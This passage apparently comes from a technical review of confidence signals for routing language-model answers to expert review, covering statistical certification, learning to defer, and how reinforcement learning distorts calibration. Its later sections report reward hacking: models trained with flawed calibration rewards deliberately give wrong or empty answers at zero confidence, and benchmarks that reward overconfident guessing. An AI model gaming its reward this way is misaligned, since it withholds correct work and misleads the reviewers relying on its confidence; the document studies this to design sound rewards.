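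The 95% describes how reliable the test is. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the test will wrongly certify the system at most 5% of the time. It will also reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row.

The 299 checks are all on answers the confidence trigger would have skipped, so they add to the normal reviews. In the running example, they would take more expert time than the whole queue of 200. The answers also have to be drawn independently from the workload, because checking 299 rewordings of ten questions would reveal little about the other questions.

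### Trying many thresholds on the same answers

The calculation assumes that someone chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If they instead try 20 thresholds and keep the one that passes, the 95% claim no longer holds. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes by luck could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The tests here share many of the same answers, so the actual chance is usually lower.

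The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds. Each of the 20 must then pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes 597 answers without an error instead of 299. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of tests with a binary search, which needs only 13 thresholds for a calibration set of 5,000. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a classifier that was about 93.5% accurate. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the system accepted 78.6% of new images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

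*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled answers and certify it on the other. Certification needs no correction because it involves only one threshold, but each step can use only half the answers.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes *fixed sequence testing*, which tests thresholds on the same data in an order chosen in advance, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. For a review rule, a sensible order starts with a strict threshold and gradually loosens it. The starting threshold still has to accept enough answers to pass, at least 299 for a target of 1%.

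In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues used an ordered search of this kind to decide which answers from language models to accept. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions about common sense, they limited the error rate to 15%. The accepted answers had an average error rate of 14.2% and included 85% of all the correct ones, compared with 49% under an earlier method. The limit was easy to meet, though, because only about 16.5% of all the model's answers were wrong.

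### Certified deferral with stated confidence

Shen applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to stated confidence in 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Shen calibrated each model on 200 questions from each test, required the bound to hold with 95% confidence, and corrected for the number of thresholds tried.

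With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 pairings had a threshold that passed:

| Model and test | Error rate if all answers are accepted | Coverage at the certified threshold | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

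On the science questions, both models were accurate enough to meet the limit without filtering, and stated confidence contributed little. Stated confidence helped more on TruthfulQA, where the error rate fell by about a third, but experts would have to review 56% of the answers.

No pairing passed with a maximum error rate of 10%, partly because the calibration sets were small. Even a system that accepts all 200 answers can make at most 12 mistakes (6%) and still be certified as having an error rate below 10%. Correcting for trying several thresholds lowers that limit further. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate of about 8% on the science questions, so a larger calibration set might have been enough to certify it.

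The weak ranking is harder to fix. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655, and most were below 0.56. The study tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, so stronger models or other confidence scores could reach higher coverage under the same procedure.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a different kind of guarantee. The method needs a loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. For a review rule, the loss can be 1 when a wrong answer skips review and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can change this loss from 1 to 0 by sending the wrong answer to an expert, but it can't change it from 0 to 1.

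Let $E(t)$ be the number of wrong answers, out of $n$ in the calibration set, that skip review at threshold $t$. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the loss within a limit $\alpha$:

$$\hat t=\min\left\{t:\frac{E(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}$$

The rule adds 1 to the number of wrong answers that skip review, in case the next answer is wrong. With 999 labelled answers and a limit of 5%, it picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 49 wrong answers skip review. The chance that the next answer is both unreviewed and wrong is then at most 5%.

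This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn. The set it drew could give a threshold with a higher error rate. A Clopper–Pearson certificate limits how often that happens, but requires a stricter threshold.

The 5% is also a share of all answers. If half the answers go to experts, up to 10% of the rest can be wrong. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, doesn't satisfy the condition on the loss because it can rise as the threshold rises. If a system accepts ten answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five right answers doubles it to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise with the threshold.

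Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extended the method to selective risk. The new guarantee depends on how far the threshold moves when one answer is removed from the data. If $K$ is the largest such move, counted in positions in the ranking, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With 999 labelled answers, a target of 5% and an average $K$ of 5, the last term is just under one percentage point, so the guaranteed limit on the error rate is about 6%. A score that ranks answers reasonably well should keep $K$ small. When the error rate stays close to the target across many thresholds, one answer can move the threshold far, which weakens the guarantee.

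### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and future questions are like random draws from the same source, answered by the same system.

This assumption fails on a new task. Shen took thresholds chosen on the science questions to keep errors below 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold accepted 96% of answers, and about half of those were wrong. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar problem with image classifiers. When they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital, its accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

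Retraining the model or changing the prompt also breaks the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* certifies mathematical answers using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Its guarantee covers the whole system, from generating an answer to deciding whether to accept it, and holds only if every part stays fixed. An organisation that switches to a newer model therefore needs fresh labels, even if the new model is better.

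A guarantee for the whole workload can also hide a high error rate in one part of it. Suppose 90% of questions are in English, with unreviewed errors on 3% of them, and the other 10% are in Swahili, with unreviewed errors on 23%. The overall rate is 5%. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each language from that language's calibration data. The guarantee then applies within every language, but each one needs its own labelled examples.

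Labels for the calibration set have to come from a random audit, because past review records cover only the answers that the trigger selected.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

The cost rule assumed that experts correct every mistake. Suppose instead that the expert's final answer is right with probability $q$, and that an expert's error costs as much as the model's. A review then costs $c+(1-q)C$ on average, and is worthwhile when

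$$q-p>\frac{c}{C}$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile only when the expert is at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than the model. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the threshold for review is a 65% chance that the model is right, down from 75% for an expert who is always right. If the expert is right only 70% of the time on some type of question, even an answer with a 50% chance of being right isn't worth reviewing.

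The best rule therefore depends on how good the expert is at each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls the problem of finding this rule *learning to defer*. Its example is a system that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment. A rule based on confidence alone would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the system should decide them itself. The paper shows that the ordinary reject option is a special case of learning to defer, where the human's expected loss is the same on every input.

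This happened in a test that used a second model in place of a human. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) passed the least confident 10% of one model's answers to Gemma 4 31B. Overall accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9% because Gemma's accuracy on those answers was about 11.5 percentage points lower than the first model's. With another model in the same study, the switch raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.0%.

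Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when reviews carry no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They argue that a model with limited capacity should learn its task and the deferral rule together, instead of estimating the two probabilities separately and comparing them. If the expert is perfect on one of two groups of patients, the model can use its capacity to fit the other group. A model trained without regard to the expert may fit both groups poorly.

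Organisations that use an already trained language model usually can't retrain it around their experts. They can still use records of the model's and the experts' mistakes to learn a rule for when to defer to an expert, instead of letting the model decide when to escalate. This requires someone to check the experts' answers as well as the model's.

Even a perfect deferral rule can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses, each determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model sees only the fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns only the fact from the patient's spoken history. Each narrows the diagnosis to two options, so each is right half the time. Any rule that uses the vital signs to choose between them is also right half the time, while a system that combines the two facts is always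 right.

Pugnana and colleagues train a second model that takes the expert's input as well as the original data. When the budget for expert input is limited, the best rule is to request it in the cases where it should reduce the expected error most. Those may not be the cases with the lowest confidence, because an expert may have nothing useful to add to some low-confidence cases.

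## What does reinforcement learning do to these signals?

Training changes a model's confidence scores as well as its answers, so a review threshold fitted to one version may fail on the next. The change can be large when a *base model*, one that has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, goes through reinforcement learning. A base model's probabilities often match its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they often no longer do. Stated confidence, token probabilities and sample agreement can each change in a different way.

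### Where a base model's calibration comes from

The first stage of training, pretraining, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that, on a group of questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A a probability of π, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln \pi-0.4\ln(1-\pi)$$

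The expected penalty is lowest at π = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at π = 0.99. The best model under this penalty therefore answers A in 60% of its samples, so its sample agreement equals its chance of being right.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to answers that can be worded in many ways. If 70% of a model's samples share a meaning that is right only 60% of the time, making all those wordings less likely would reduce the penalty. Pretraining should find that improvement when it is easy to learn, which they argue is the case when the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed across meanings.

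Researchers drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. When base models answered directly, agreement among a model's samples was well calibrated in nearly every test, for small models as well as large ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, agreement was too low relative to accuracy. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more frequent than the next.

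### Why a reward for correct answers makes samples agree

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, the expected reward is

$$0.6\pi+0.4(1-\pi)=0.4+0.2\pi$$

Answering A 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.52. Always answering A earns 0.60, the most this model can get. Training therefore pushes π, the probability of answering A, towards 1 until ten samples all give A, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

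The 60% describes a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. Each question has a fixed right answer, and a model that learned to tell the A questions from the B questions would get them all right. The false agreement appears on questions the model still can't tell apart.

The size of the push depends on how much likelier A is. If $z$ is the difference between the network's raw scores for A and B, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their chances of being right, the expected reward rises with $z$ at the rate

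$$(p_A-p_B)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

This is positive even if A is only 51% likely to be right, so with enough training, the model's answers come to agree even when the choice is nearly a coin-flip. It shrinks as π approaches 1, so real training stops short of complete agreement.

Suppose the model also faces questions on which A is right 95% of the time. If both kinds of question start with calibrated probabilities and follow this rule, the probability of A on the second kind reaches about 0.998 by the time it reaches 0.99 on the first. The second kind still has the higher probability, but a reviewer comparing ten samples per question would hardly see the difference. All ten would agree 90% of the time on the first kind and 98% on the second, so most of the answers would tie.

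Developers can slow this process with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. If the penalty has weight β, the best odds for A are the original odds multiplied by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If π starts at 0.6, its best value is 0.92 when β is 0.1 and 0.99 when β is 0.05. Some developers leave the penalty out.

### Does every optimum put all its probability on one response?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the same objective. Its Proposition 4.1 states that any optimal model assigns a probability of 1 to a single correct response, unless training also rewards variety.

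That claim is too strong, because a model can earn the maximum reward without putting all its probability on one response. Suppose "42", "The answer is 42" and a full worked solution are all correct. A model that writes each of them a third of the time earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, the same as if it always wrote "42". The proof uses a theorem from linear programming which guarantees that at least one optimum puts all its probability on one response, but doesn't rule out optima that spread it over several. The paper's appendix notes that any distribution over correct responses earns the same reward.

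A model that maximizes the objective puts all its probability on correct responses, and it can concentrate on one of them without lowering the objective. If a question has a single right answer, sample agreement for such a model is 1, but the probability of any particular wording can still be low. Whether that probability rises during training depends on the algorithm and the starting model.

The weaker statement doesn't produce overconfidence on the training questions either, since a model at such an optimum always answers them correctly. For new questions, Ma and colleagues add that a network gives similar probabilities to similar inputs, so a question that resembles a training question may get an equally concentrated response even if its right answer is different. This step requires concentration, which the proposition doesn't prove, though it does occur in their experiments.

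### Grading that rewards guessing

A right-or-wrong reward also affects whether a model answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

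On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data and algorithms, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks encourage guessing even when no single training run rewards it directly.

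By the same reasoning as in the scheme by Wu and colleagues, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from late 2025 instructions equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four had negative scores under both, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. The test shows that the finished models were overconfident, but it didn't include earlier versions, so it can't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence.

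When a model guesses instead of declining to answer, a review system loses a useful warning, because a declined question can go straight to an expert while a guess looks like any other answer. The model could still guess and state an honest confidence of 5%, but a reward that depends only on correctness gives it no incentive to do so. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* whether the model writes 5% or 100%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a reward meets the condition for honest reporting only weakly, because every report, honest or not, earns the maximum expected reward.

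### How preference training rewards confident wording

Training on human preferences can directly reward high stated confidence. It usually relies on a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) took pairs of responses with known preferences and made copies of each response that differed only in an added confidence score out of 10. The reward models usually rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, for preferred and rejected responses alike.

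Preference data rarely includes stated confidence, so a reward model has little chance to learn that high confidence is bad when the answer is wrong. Confident wording may also have been more common in the preferred responses, but Leng and colleagues didn't trace the source of the bias toward high confidence. If each point of confidence adds 0.1 to the reward regardless of the answer, the language model being trained gets the most reward by stating a confidence of 10 every time.

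The team tested this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training against a reward model. A quarter of the suitable prompts asked for a confidence score, and an ordinary reward model rated the replies. When Llama-3-8B answered science questions without written reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 before training to 0.50 after it.

The other results for that model show why, since they imply that it stated full confidence practically every time, even on a school mathematics test where about nine out of ten answers were wrong. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence. Accuracy and ECE added up to 1.00 on both the science questions (0.904 and 0.096) and school mathematics (0.105 and 0.895).

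Ordinary PPO, without requests for confidence during training, had a less consistent effect. In Leng and colleagues' detailed results for Llama, ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons, usually because accuracy rose, although the model's stated confidence moved towards the top of the scale. For Mistral-7B answering without written reasoning, ECE rose in five of six comparisons. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, which fits these Mistral results better than the Llama ones.

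### Token probabilities and agreement after preference training

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) contains the best-known evidence on token probabilities. Two plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after further training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

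The plots cover one model on one kind of question, and they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other steps in that further training. A model can also be worse calibrated than its base model and still be well calibrated by the standards of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

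Later experiments come closer to isolating the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues measured sample agreement in the base Mistral-7B model, a version trained to imitate example responses, and the imitation-trained version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This result fits their account of where calibration comes from, because imitation training uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining.

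Some of the damage to calibration is easy to repair. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a model trained with DPO from 0.195 to 0.113.

In the other instruction-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, agreement between samples was usually too high. The exception was school mathematics with written reasoning, where agreement was still too low, as it had been for the base models. On harder competition-style problems it was too high. Making samples agree more often can therefore improve calibration where the most common answer is nearly always right, and worsen it where that answer is often wrong. These models had gone through various kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

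### What RLVR did to Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode switched off. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did not penalise the model for moving away from its original version.

Average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines this score as the product of all the token probabilities, but it is probably an average per token, because a product would be much lower for long solutions. If so, the typical probability of a particular 100-token passage rose from about 3 in a million to 13%, and repeated samples would look much more alike.

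The team measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text gives these figures for the 2024 AIME competition, but its table lists them as averages over five problem sets and shows 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME 2024.

Over the same five sets, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the published formula, the overconfidence measure is one part of ECE, so it can't exceed ECE. The reported values don't fit that formula, but they would make sense if the team averaged only over the answers in the overconfident bins. In that case, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew within those bins, but the bins may have held fewer answers, so the result doesn't establish that overconfidence grew across all the answers.

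Stated confidence changed differently. Its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, and the overconfidence measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, so its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose about twice as much, by 11 percentage points.

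### The same training on two kinds of test

An improvement that comes from accuracy may disappear on other tasks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed.

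On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Both results occurred because training raised the model's average stated confidence from about 93% to almost 100%, on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. After training, accuracy plus ECE comes to 1.00 on both, and the Brier scores (0.37 and 0.46) equal the error rates, as they would if the model always stated 100%. On HotpotQA, only the gain in accuracy hid the rise in confidence.

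RLVR training can't have directly rewarded the model for stating 100%, because the model didn't state a confidence during training. Damani and colleagues asked for one only when they tested the finished model. Ma and colleagues' analysis suggests that training could raise confidence indirectly. If responses that look more confident are also right more often, making right responses more common also raises average confidence. This could explain a modest rise, but hardly a model that states 100% even when it is wrong.

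### A bias in the training algorithm

The way an algorithm processes rewards can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied partly random outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. Their models predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual result. This is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability matches the model's actual belief, so the reward itself favoured honest predictions.

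GRPO still produced extreme ones. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, and the division causes the problem. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | 0.9 relative to the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
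|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 20% | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |

Without the division, the average signal for 0.9 is 0.8 × 0.126 − 0.2 × 0.549 = −0.009, so training slightly discourages it. With the division, the signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training strongly encourages it. The division makes the large penalty for being confidently wrong the same size as the small bonus for being confidently right. In this two-prediction case, training favors the more extreme prediction whenever the event is more likely than not.

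Bereket and Leskovec saw this pattern in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. GRPO ended up predicting 99%, the highest value allowed, for every category above 50%, and 1% for every category below. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on cells, using data from real experiments:

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
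|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Removing the division is a simple remedy, but it applies to training in which the reward depends on the stated probability. It wouldn't stop a right-or-wrong reward from favouring the most likely answer every time, because that incentive exists even without the division.

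### Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse

A review queue depends on discrimination, which can move in the opposite direction from calibration. In these RLVR experiments, ECE fell wherever accuracy rose substantially, while AUROC fell in every row:

| Test and signal | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
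| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA, stated confidence | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, other tasks, stated confidence | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

Both base models' stated confidence was already a weak signal, so reinforcement learning had little useful ranking to destroy in these experiments. The mathematics averages also give small competition sets the same weight as larger ones, although a few answers can noticeably change the AUROC on a small set.

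Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken these signals. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three test sets, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. Devic and colleagues found that reasoning training usually improved how well stated confidence ranked answers, though not all of that training was reinforcement learning. The reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested also gave useful scores.

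One signal can also remain useful when another fails. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer had an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36, almost as bad as that of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues don't give the base model's AUROC for this signal, so training may have raised or lowered it. Of 1,000 answers from the trained model, 370 would be wrong. With stated confidence at 100% for every answer, 200 reviews would find about 74 of the errors, no better than choosing at random, while token probabilities would still give reviewers a useful order.

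## Can training make the reports trustworthy again?

An ordinary RLVR reward is unaffected by stated confidence, so the obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on it. Damani and colleagues did this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

### A reward for the answer and for the number

During RLCR training the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Software checks the answer and sets $y$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

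$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer scores 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 but 0.19 at 0.1. A wrong answer scores -0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and -0.01 at 0.1.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average reward depends on the reported confidence $q$ only through its squared distance from $p$, so it is highest when the model reports honestly, with $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, honest reports give average rewards of 0.36 and 0.16, so the more probable answer still gets the higher reward. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero.

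The correctness term is essential. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report earns $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 for the 60% answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already been through RLVR. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

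The proof takes $p$ as given. If the model can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones, the honest confidence report is the same for both, so RLCR can make the reported confidence accurate on average without making it useful for ranking answers.

### What RLCR did to Qwen2.5-7B

The main experiment used the same base model and altered HotpotQA questions as the RLVR run described earlier. Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether each answer was right, given the question and the RLVR model's solution. The last two columns show averages over six question sets not used in training.

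| Model and score | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
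| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the token probabilities of the ordinary RLVR model ranked answers best, even though they were badly calibrated. An organisation that only wanted to rank answers for review, and whose questions resembled the training set, could have skipped RLCR. On the other tasks, the token probabilities fell to an AUROC of 0.60, while RLCR's stated confidence held at 0.68.

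An ECE of 0.21 on those other tasks is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several different answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each. The total should have been at most 1, since only one answer could be right. It clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other tasks, so the model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

Results on a single question set can also mislead. The RLVR model almost always stated 85% to 100% confidence, which made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

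In a parallel run on mathematics, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.9% to 72.7%). Its AUROC was 0.67, well below the separate classifier's 0.78. RLCR matched the classifier only after a warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up also lowered accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do that brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

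Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model without its analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249. Prompting the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gains in ranking were smaller on other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.51 with RLVR and 0.58 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B went from 0.53 to 0.58. Qwen3-8B's ECE was still fairly high with RLCR, at 0.23.

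### Rewards that pay for a wrong answer

A small change to the formula can undo the proof. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and counts the Brier penalty twice. An honest report then earns, on average,

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt loses 0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing, so it scores better than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*.

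They also worked out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, an honest report is always among the best choices, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, exactly when

$$c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)=0,\qquad f'(c)\ge 0\ge g'(c),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

The equation makes the honest report a turning point of the expected reward, and the first pair of inequalities makes it a maximum. The condition at zero confidence preserves the model's incentive to answer correctly. For an honest model, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right, $p$, at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this gap is smallest at $p=0$, so checking it there is enough.

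RLCR only just meets the condition, because $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0. Doubling the penalty lowers $f(0)$ to −1 but leaves $g(0)$ at 0, so the reward no longer meets it.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards to see whether models exploit the loophole. These are the accuracies on a variant of HotpotQA with some passages removed:

| Difficulty | Correctness only | RLCR reward | Doubled penalty |
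|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the break-even point. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The formula doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall, because a loophole in the reward does harm only if the model happens to learn to exploit it during training. On the DeepMath problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty, including on the easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. On BigMath, it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems there.

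Damani and colleagues had a similar problem with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer and zero confidence nearly every time, while with the Brier penalty it was right on 34% of tasks. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and was only slightly less accurate than RLCR. Tan and colleagues found no sign of hacking when they cut the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19 and kept confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

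A review team could easily mistake this failure for success, because the deliberately wrong answers carry zero confidence, so they go to the front of the queue and the calibration figures look excellent. Experts then spend their time on questions the model could have answered. On 1,000 hard questions from the table, the number of right answers would fall from 210 to 96. Overall accuracy can hide this loss if the model improves on easy questions at the same time, so a developer needs to compare accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only for correctness.

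### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after RLCR, compared with 60.4% after ordinary RLVR.

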